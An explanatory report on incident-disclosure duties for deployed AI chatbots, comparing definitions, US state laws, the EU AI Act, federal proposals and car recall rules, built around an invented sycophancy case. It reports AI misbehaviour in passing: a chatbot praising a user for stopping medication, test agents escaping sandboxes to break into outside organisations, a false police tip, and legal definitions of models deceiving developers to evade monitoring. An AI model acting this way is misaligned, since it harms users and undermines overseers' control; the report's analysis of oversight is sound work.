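# Incident Disclosure Obligations for Deployed AI Chatbots

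## What a chatbot incident is and who finds out

A chatbot is a program that uses an AI model to compose a new reply to each message in ordinary language. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, although Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. People ask chatbots about their homework, illnesses and debts, and some of the answers cause harm. An incident disclosure obligation is a legal duty on the company behind a chatbot to tell someone outside the company about such harm, or about a fault likely to cause it. Aviation and medicine have had reporting systems for decades, but the duties for AI are new and patchy. In the United States, Merken and Scarcella reported in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), no broad rule requires a developer to disclose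 dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

### Incident, near miss and defect

An invented example helps separate the terms. A company ships an update meant to make its chatbot warmer. Afterwards, the chatbot tends to endorse whatever users say they have decided, including decisions to stop taking prescribed medication. A man taking lithium, a mood stabilizer for bipolar disorder, tells the chatbot that he feels well and is done with the pills. The chatbot congratulates him. He stops that day, and three weeks later he is in a psychiatric ward. A woman gets a similar reply about her blood-pressure tablets but thinks it silly and keeps taking them.

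The update is a defect, meaning a fault in the product itself. A defect may have caused many incidents or none yet. The man's admission to hospital is an incident, an event in which a chatbot's behaviour causes or contributes to harm. The woman's exchange is a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Harm here includes psychological harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, lists sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with its user) as an AI malfunction when it encourages delusions or self-harm.

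Separating the defect from the incidents makes counting easier. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) treat it as unsettled whether a failure that recurs or harms many people is one incident or many. The example has one defect and one incident for each person harmed. The separation also affects timing, because under a duty to disclose only incidents, the company may stay quiet until the man is in the ward, even if its engineers knew on the first day what the update did.

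Other bodies define incidents differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under these definitions, an "incident" involves actual harm. Near misses are "hazards", as are faults in a system's design or training that could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, counts "near harm" as an incident. Its editors call harm that has yet to occur or come to light an "issue", as *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents.

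| In the example | OECD | AI Incident Database | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's hospital admission | incident | incident | incident (harm event) |
| The reply the woman ignored | hazard | incident (near harm) | incident (near miss) |
| The update, before it hurts anyone | hazard | issue | issue or flaw |

A drafter who takes a definition from one of these columns and statistics from another can accidentally write a duty that covers the woman's exchange, or one that omits it. Some definitions of an incident are broader still. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes US federal guidance of October 2026 on AI agents in training and evaluation. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent breaking through its operator's limits, whether or not that affects anyone outside the developer.

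### Who holds the evidence

A chatbot may involve two companies, a developer that trains the underlying model and an operator that offers the chatbot to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, whereas a pharmacy chain that puts its own name on a chatbot built on another company's model is only an operator. European law divides the roles differently. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents that applies the EU terms, a "provider" puts a system on the market under its own name, a "deployer" uses a system under its authority, and an "upstream provider" supplied the component that failed. Under these definitions, the pharmacy chain could be a provider even though it never trained a model.

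Suppose the man had been typing to the pharmacy's chatbot. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which deals with tracing AI agents to their owners, models who holds which evidence in such an arrangement. The developer logs the text entering and leaving its model, along with the time, session and account, and sees nothing else. The operator controls the standing instructions, the tools and any changes made to text before it reaches the model. So the developer would see a stream of messages from a pharmacy chain's account, while the pharmacy would know which customer was writing.

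Together, the two companies hold nearly all the evidence about why the chatbot gave that reply. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, identify seven things that AI companies have and the people who sue them mostly lack: the model, its data, internal documents, logs of use, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Courts want claimants to justify a request for evidence, but the justification is often in the evidence itself. Older software disputes suggest that judges do not reliably resolve this problem. Cen, Ismael and Zheng surveyed 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples, and the court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

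The company can also look across conversations, while the man sees one reply and cannot tell whether it was a fluke or went to ten thousand others. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that some harms are visible only through this kind of aggregate monitoring, and that a developer who could have detected a growing pattern and did not is at fault whether or not the harm was preventable. Such monitoring raises privacy concerns, since few people want a company combing through their conversations about their health. The paper notes that a developer might choose a design in which nobody can detect the pattern and then cite privacy as the reason. Still, the conflict between monitoring and privacy is real. By June 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case had ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs even where users had deleted them, and OpenAI was appealing on privacy grounds.

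The company usually doesn't know the outcome. It has the chatbot's congratulations on file but no record of the hospital admission, and the hospital quite possibly doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of psychiatric patients' use of AI, found no validated questions for doctors to ask about it, and no evidence on whether chatbot advice makes these patients more or less likely to keep taking their medicine. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* warns that doctors may be missing or under-reporting such effects because they do not routinely ask about AI use.

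The remaining sources are users and the people around them. Users have their own chat histories, which can provide detailed evidence if someone collects them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from 19 people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey, others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and journalists referred a few more after looking into the events behind the chats. A sample like this omits anyone who does not believe the chatbot harmed them, and people with delusions may not recognise the harm. A relative may notice first, and may know about the chatbot when the doctor does not. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers identified others.

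Automated monitoring by the companies does not catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, raised 38.3% of the cases. Those were faults inside a company's own systems. Monitors would probably do worse at detecting harm outside those systems, such as a user's relapse at home.

### Who needs to hear about it

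Disclosure means telling anyone outside the company about an incident or defect. A report is a disclosure to a public authority, whether or not anyone publishes it. If the company in the example files a form with a health regulator, that is a report. If it emails the users who received the bad advice, that is a disclosure but not a report. The man's sister writing to the company's help desk is neither, although in everyday speech she has "reported" the problem.

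Affected users have the most urgent need for information, though a short notice is enough. Someone who stopped taking a medication last week because a chatbot encouraged it can call a doctor today if they learn that the encouragement came from a fault. They can also save the conversation before it disappears. Usually only the operator can contact these users individually.

Unlike users, a regulator can demand documents, order a fix, and compare different companies' accounts. Hoefer expects a body of reports to show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them, and to help officials tell new kinds of failure from familiar ones. Wei and Heim note that a reporting system can aim at learning or at accountability but rarely achieves both, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer awkward facts.

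Other developers need to know what changed in the model's training or instructions, but not the man's name. If a change intended to add warmth also made a model applaud bad medical decisions, a competitor training for warmth could test for the same effect before release. These technical details are the part of an incident that a company is most likely to regard as a trade secret.

Public disclosure of incidents would reach doctors, who might start asking patients about chatbots, and parents choosing what to allow at home. Insurers could, according to Hoefer, learn which precautions reduce risk, and courts could better judge whether a failure was foreseeable. Disclosure also helps a plaintiff establish what the company knew and when, so companies have a reason to tell the public less than they tell anyone else.

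### Three dates

Every deadline depends on when the event happened, when the company detected it and when the company told someone. Hoefer illustrates the gaps between these dates with an episode from Anthropic's testing, in which one of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Nearly all of it fell before detection, so a deadline running from detection would have shortened it very little.

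Each of these dates is open to interpretation. Suppose the invented update went out on 1 March and the man entered hospital on 22 March. His sister complained on 25 March, engineers reproduced the behaviour on 8 April, and the company told a regulator on 20 April. If the limit is fifteen days, the company is two weeks late counting from the admission and eleven days late counting from the complaint. If "detected" means that engineers had confirmed the fault, the company reported three days early. The event date is 1 March if the event is the defect rather than the incident. The disclosure date also depends on the audience, since the company may tell a regulator weeks before it tells users.

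Official forms have not resolved this. The European Commission's draft template asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not formally define them. The end could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If the company withdrew the update on 9 April and the man stayed in the ward until May, the two end dates are weeks apart. One modest remedy in their survey is for reporters to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

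### How a chatbot differs from a car or a device

Most experience with defect reporting comes from physical products, and some of it does not transfer to chatbots. An investigator can take a cracked brake part out of a wreck and examine it, but a chatbot can give different outputs to the same input, as Cen and her co-authors note. Retyping the man's message therefore proves little, whether the new answer is sensible or bad. The defect is a change in how often the chatbot gives bad answers. For example, it might applaud stopping medication in 2 of 1,000 test conversations before the update and in 90 of 1,000 afterwards. Someone must run both versions to measure that change, but the developer may have retired the old one or altered the new one by the time anybody asks.

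Providers also change chatbots without their users' consent and often without their knowledge. The man with the lithium, for example, could not have said which version congratulated him. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI providers disclose about changes after release. A provider can alter a chatbot's behaviour by retraining the model, editing its standing instructions, adjusting a safety filter or routing messages to a different model. Seven of the nine ran a consumer chatbot alongside their service for programmers, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version of the model was running the chatbot. A single rater scored the companies, with a co-author checking the evidence, and the scores cover only what outsiders can see. Better records are feasible. Replicate, a firm that hosts models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so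 an evaluator can later check that the version is the same.

Chatbots are much easier to repair than cars because the developer can restore the earlier version (a rollback) for everyone within hours, without owners driving to a garage. This does not always hold when other companies serve the same model. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own service, according to Abraham and Bucknall. While car owners find out about a fault because the carmaker has to contact them to get it fixed, a chatbot company can fix a fault without telling the people who have already stopped their medication, and they remain off it.

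The last difference is the hardest for a drafter. A failed brake acts on the car directly, but the chatbot's reply had no effect on the man until he decided to act on it. He might have stopped the lithium anyway, as many patients do. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. A definition that required proof of sole cause would exclude that case, and probably the man's too, so the definition of an incident should include the word "contributes".

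Scale makes single cases even harder to interpret. With 1.2 billion weekly users, some people will stop taking a medication and fall ill after talking to a chatbot even if every reply is faultless. A defect that led one weekly user in a million to stop would add 1,200 people to that group, spread across so many clinics that few doctors would see more than one.

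## What companies must already report

California, New York and Illinois each have a law that requires AI developers to report certain incidents to the state, and the European Union's AI Act contains two similar duties. Congress has passed no equivalent. The state legislators were worried about catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control, and most harm from chatbots is very different. Someone drafting a duty for chatbots can borrow deadlines and penalties from these laws, but the definitions are less useful, because the American ones would not require anyone to report the case of the man who stopped taking his lithium.

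### Three states, one definition

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois modelled much of its law on the other two but added a yearly independent audit of large developers.

All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws do not cover an operator that only puts its name on a chatbot built on another company's model, however many customers it has.

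What these companies must report is a "critical safety incident". The definition is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the Californian text, in New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) and in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Any of four events qualifies:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), modifies them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
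- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens inside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if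 a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Information does not count if people could already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | any frontier developer | any frontier developer | any frontier developer |
| What they must report | the four events above | the same | the same |
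| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | the same | the same |
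| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | an office within the Department of Financial Services | the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Can the public see the report? | no; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | no; yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | no; yearly anonymised summary from 2029 |

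Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clauses in California, Illinois and New York cover only large frontier developers. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the New York clause. A start-up with little revenue that has trained a frontier model with investors' money would break the law by not reporting, but these clauses would not allow a fine.

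When the reporting period starts can matter as much as whether it lasts 72 hours or fifteen days. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody at the company has reached a conclusion. California's fifteen days start at "discovering" the incident, but SB 53 does not define that word. Suppose a covered incident had the same dates as the invented lithium case, in which a relative complained on 25 March and engineers confirmed the problem on 8 April. If the complaint started the period, the report was due on 28 March in New York and 9 April in California. If only the engineers' confirmation did, it was due on 11 April in New York and 23 April in California. A Californian developer has a reason to argue for the later start, and New York's wording makes that argument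 harder.

The lithium case would not be a covered incident in any of the three states. A catastrophic risk must involve help with a weapon, a crime committed without oversight or an escape from control, so bad medical advice would not qualify even if the update had put sixty people in hospital. The best argument for the man's family would be that a chatbot behaving in a way its developer never intended is a "loss of control", since none of the three laws defines that phrase or sets a minimum number of victims for it. The argument is weak because the developer could have restored the earlier version at any time.

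Legislators considered wider definitions. Amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have covered the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes that version, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the clause that repealed it. Even the wider version was about disasters and would have covered some near misses, but probably not a chatbot that praises a bad decision.

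A required report can be short. The forms must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The laws do not require developers to report the model version, the number of people exposed, or the fix. Developers may amend a report as they learn more, but they do not have to.

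It is also unclear what happens to a report after a company files it. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the Californian law covers harm only above a high threshold, and that the consequences of a company's report are uncertain. All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California's legislature justified its exemption in SB 53 by saying that a report may contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is persuasive for a stolen model, but much less so for an update that has already been withdrawn. The agencies may pass reports to other parts of government. Members of the public can also file reports, but the agencies are required to review only those from developers.

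Under SB 53, a large developer could legally bind itself to report serious injuries from its chatbot by promising to do so in its safety framework. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in its guide to frontier regulation that large developers must publish such a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for breaking a commitment in it. But the framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, and promising more exposes the developer to fines with no obvious reward.

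### The EU's two articles

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes much closer to covering ordinary chatbots. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if it took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information about the incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

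Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list in the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do.

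Both articles define a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to the health of even one person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters for chatbots because they almost always cause harm by influencing a user's decision. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 gives the example of a system that misreads a medical image and so leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. A chatbot that leads a patient to stop the right treatment is a similar case.

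Article 55 gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, supplies them:

| Type of serious incident | Code of Practice, for Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | no separate deadline |
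| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The Article 73 deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it can file an incomplete report first. Developers that sign the Code also commit to updating their reports at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and to filing a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The American laws let companies decide whether to provide updates.

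Article 73 also bars a provider investigating an incident from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Read strictly, this covers rolling a chatbot back to an earlier version, the industry's preferred fix. The provider would not have to leave a dangerous chatbot running, but it would have to tell the authorities before replacing the faulty version, and would be wise to keep a copy of that version.

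The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies planning around these dates should check them against the amended Act. The Commission issued a draft form for Article 73 with its guidance, and a different one for general-purpose models in November 2025.

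#### When a chatbot is covered

An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, even if people ask it about their illnesses, because the classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. If the pharmacy chain in the invented example offers its chatbot for questions about opening hours and deliveries, Article 73 does not apply, even if customers talk to it about lithium. If the chain advertises it as a tool for deciding who needs urgent treatment, the chatbot may well be high-risk, in which case the chain takes on the provider's duties even though another company trained the model. Companies therefore have some control over whether they are covered. Ruling out medical purposes in the terms of use helps to keep a chatbot outside Article 73, although it does little to stop customers from asking medical questions.

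Article 55 works differently because its reporting duty depends on the model, whatever the chatbot is for. The models behind the most popular chatbots are well above the threshold, so their developers have this duty. A psychiatric admission plausibly counts as serious harm to health, so if the man had been in Lyon and using one of these chatbots, its developer would plausibly have had to report the case to the AI Office. A developer that had signed the Code would have had fifteen days to do so after learning of the model's involvement.

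That may not be a firm duty. Article 55 regulates models, while the definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, and a chatbot is a system that contains a model. When the pharmacy writes the chatbot's instructions, the model's developer can argue that the system malfunctioned but the model did not. The article also belongs to a set of rules about systemic risk, meaning large-scale effects of the most capable models, and a developer could argue that those rules were never meant to cover one patient's relapse. The wording of the reporting duty contains no such limit, but until the AI Office or a court settles the point, a reluctant company can read the duty more narrowly than a cautious one. A developer also cannot report the admission if it never learns of it.

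The first dispute over enforcement concerns testing, not chatbots in public use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. US lawmakers have been debating stronger controls since then, according to Merken and Scarcella. Anthropic later reported that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office judged the documents both companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays an October news report. The office also asked about monitoring how people use the models, which does concern chatbots.

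Stanciuc (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote on 6 December that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, which for either company is far more than the American maximums. The obstacle is an exemption for research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the episodes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A company cannot rely on this exemption for a chatbot already on the market.

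### Demands and proposals in Washington

Federal incident reporting for AI so far consists of bills, a demand and some voluntary guidance. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", Merken and Scarcella reported in September. Under another bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists much the same four events as the state laws, but it does not mention death or injury as a condition for reporting loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights. That would make many more events inside AI companies reportable, but few, if any, more involving chatbot users.

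A federal law could also change what the states receive. Each of the three state laws lets officials designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent, and a developer can then meet the state duty by following the federal rule. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept only a federal regime that includes independent audits.

In October 2026, after an Anthropic model under test had filed visa applications on a live State Department website, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over the companies. The demand's legal force is doubtful. A White House task force cannot create a duty for private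 companies unless Congress has given the executive the power to impose one, and less than a month earlier Merken and Scarcella had found no general federal duty to report such behaviour. According to Hoefer, the task force put an official in charge of designing a process for receiving reports only days after making the demand, which adds to the doubt. Companies may still comply, because the government is a large customer and ignoring the White House would be a commercial risk even for a developer within its rights.

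The federal standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) a day after that appointment. It sets out ten voluntary practices, the last three of which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance is intended for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

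Its central term is the control incident, in which an agent breaks through its operator's explicit or implied limits, including safeguards for human oversight. The agent's action must also be significant and "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Hoefer notes that an outsider manipulating the agent with hidden instructions is not primarily a control incident. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance opens a channel for sharing both with the three agencies.

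These definitions fit a chatbot only when it can take actions. If the pharmacy's chatbot had had access to the ordering system and had cancelled the man's prescription unprompted, against the chain's rules, that could well have been a control incident. Instead, it congratulated him on stopping in reply to his message, and the operator had deployed it to answer messages. The harm was far worse than in many control incidents, but the chatbot did not cross any boundary.

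Other federal work is broader in scope. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants that covered harm from misuse and malfunction as well as from unintended actions. (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for advanced AI.) That scope could include harm from a sycophantic chatbot. Plans for future work include clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. NIST has not yet turned any of this into a rule or a reporting form.

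### Older laws that sometimes apply

Some general laws, mostly about data and security, already require companies to disclose failures. They also apply to chatbot operators.

According to Merken and Scarcella, all 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information, and federal statutes add duties in fields such as healthcare and finance. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to notify the data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If a fault showed one customer's conversations about lithium to another customer, the pharmacy would probably have to tell someone, although in the United States this depends on the state and on what the conversations contained. The law may require the pharmacy to notify the man if the chatbot leaks his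 messages, but not if its reply to them puts him in hospital.

Public companies in the United States must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. This rule excludes most chatbot harm, because bad advice is not a cybersecurity incident and a single injury is rarely material to a large company. The four days begin only when the company makes that determination, which can be weeks after the incident. The rule does not apply to privately held developers.

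The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include concealing known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. This authority sets no reporting deadline or form, but it does limit what a company can safely say. If the engineers had confirmed on 8 April that the update encouraged people to stop their medication, and the company had advertised the chatbot on 9 April as a safe source of health advice, the Commission would have a plausible case. It would be harder to pursue a company that had said nothing.

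The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, is the strictest of these laws on timing. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in a product with digital elements, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform the affected users. A chatbot app that people install on a phone, together with the servers it needs, probably counts as such a product, but a chatbot that exists only as a website probably does not. The duty covers only security, so it would apply if an attacker took over a chatbot and made it give harmful advice, but not if the chatbot gave the same advice because of its training.

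### Harms that no rule covers

The table applies these laws to a few cases, assuming that the chatbot runs on one of the large developers' models.

| What happened | Report required in the US? | Report required in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A user stops a medication on the chatbot's encouragement and enters hospital | no | probably, under Article 55 |
| A user gets the same encouragement and ignores it | no | no |
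| Engineers find that an update encourages users to stop medication, and know of no victim | no | no |
| A user becomes convinced of a delusion, loses a job and never sees a doctor | no | doubtful |
| A user loses savings on an investment the chatbot invented | no | doubtful |
| The chatbot shows a user someone else's medical questions | often, under state breach laws | usually, under data protection law |

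In the United States, apart from the chatbot laws on self-harm and violence, companies must report an incident only when data leaks. In the EU, the unclear cases depend on legal terms that nobody has yet tested on a chatbot. A lasting delusion may count as serious harm to health, but a company could reasonably object that it had no way to know without a diagnosis. Lost savings may count as serious harm to property, though that phrase suggests physical damage.

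The most awkward gap is a defect that the company knows about but that has not yet caused harm, because reporting it could prevent the most harm. When its engineers find the fault, the company knows what the update does and can estimate how many people it has reached. Neither EU article requires an incident report until a serious outcome has occurred. Under the American laws, the only event that can qualify without any harm is a model deceiving its own developer. A company can therefore find such a fault, withdraw the update and tell no one without breaking any of these laws.

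Operators are another gap in the reporting rules. If the pharmacy built its chatbot on a small model, below even the EU's threshold, and kept the chatbot out of the high-risk categories, neither the pharmacy nor the developer would have to report an incident in Europe or in any of the three states, even a death. At least one legislator has tried to cover companies based on the chatbot they offer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill from Representative Daniel Didech, would in its original form have required a "large chatbot provider" to report safety incidents to the Attorney General. SB 315, the law Illinois enacted, has no such category.

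The AI-specific duties also do not directly help the other people who received the bad advice. SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and both EU articles require companies to report to a public authority, but none requires them to notify their users. If the developer had reported the Lyon man's case on time, the AI Office would know about the update, but a woman in Marseille who had stopped taking her tablets the same week would still have no reason to call her doctor.

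## How carmakers report defects and run recalls

A US carmaker that finds a dangerous fault must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the fault has not yet hurt anyone. It must also write to the owners and fix the cars for free. The AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU contain no such duty, which makes car recalls an obvious model for chatbots. The recall system dates from 1966, so there has been time to see how companies get around it.

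### From a fault to a recall

The federal statute defines a defect loosely, as any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. It is a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. A federal appeals court gave a more precise test in 1975, in a case about wheels that broke on General Motors (GM) pickup trucks, when it held that a vehicle is defective if a significant number of failures occur in normal use. Whether the number is significant depends partly on how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safe driving. The government can prove a defect from the record of failures alone, without showing what is wrong with the metal.

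*49 C.F.R. Part 573* requires a carmaker to report a defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it is related to safety. In 1971, the truck maker International Harvester asked for fifteen days (Carter, 1971, *FMVSR Interpretation*). The limit is still five, but the first report needs little more than the maker's name, the affected vehicles and a description of the defect. The carmaker can send the rest later, including a chronology of the events that led to its determination.

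The five days start when the company decides that a defect exists, but it can't avoid reporting by never deciding. A federal court held in 1983 that the duty also covers a defect the maker should have recognised. To enforce this, though, NHTSA has to establish what the company knew, and most of the evidence is in the company's files.

The maker then has 60 days from filing its report to send the owners a letter. A federal regulation, *49 C.F.R. Part 577*, prescribes much of the wording, so the maker cannot present the recall as a routine improvement. The maker must write that it "has decided that a defect which relates to motor vehicle safety exists", and must explain the danger and how to get the free remedy. It may not imply in the letter that there is no defect. The envelope must be marked "SAFETY RECALL NOTICE" in capitals.

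The remedy can be a repair, a replacement or a refund, and it is free for vehicles up to 15 years old. The maker reports its progress every quarter for at least six quarters, unless it finishes sooner. Many owners never bring their cars in. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2011 that about 65% of recalled vehicles got the repair within 18 months.

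### Early warning and the GM ignition switch

Congress added a second duty in 2000 with the TREAD Act, after Firestone tyres broke apart on Ford Explorers and more than 200 people died. Ford had been replacing tyres in other countries without telling NHTSA. The act requires makers to send NHTSA raw data that may point to a defect before anyone has admitted one. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put this requirement into effect.

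Carmakers that produce at least 5,000 light vehicles a year must file a report with NHTSA within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The report gives the number of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and field reports (accounts of problems from dealers, fleets and the company's own staff). It also lists each incident in which someone has claimed that a vehicle caused a death or injury. According to *49 C.F.R. Subpart C*, the report covers vehicles from the current model year and the nine before it. Smaller makers report only deaths. If airbag complaints about one model double in a quarter, NHTSA can ask about them while the maker is still deciding whether the model has a defect.

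GM failed to meet both duties in the case of its ignition switch. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a jolt could knock it out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers knew about the stalling by 2005 but treated it as an inconvenience to customers, according to Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM later hired to investigate. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number, so colleagues could not understand why the airbags worked better in newer cars. An expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt found the answer in 2013 by comparing an old switch with a newer one.

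GM reported its ignition switch defect in February 2014. In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted that some employees had known since about spring 2012 that the switch could stop airbags from deploying. GM therefore took about 20 months to make a report that was due within five working days. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM paid NHTSA $35 million, the maximum at the time, and $900 million to settle the criminal case.

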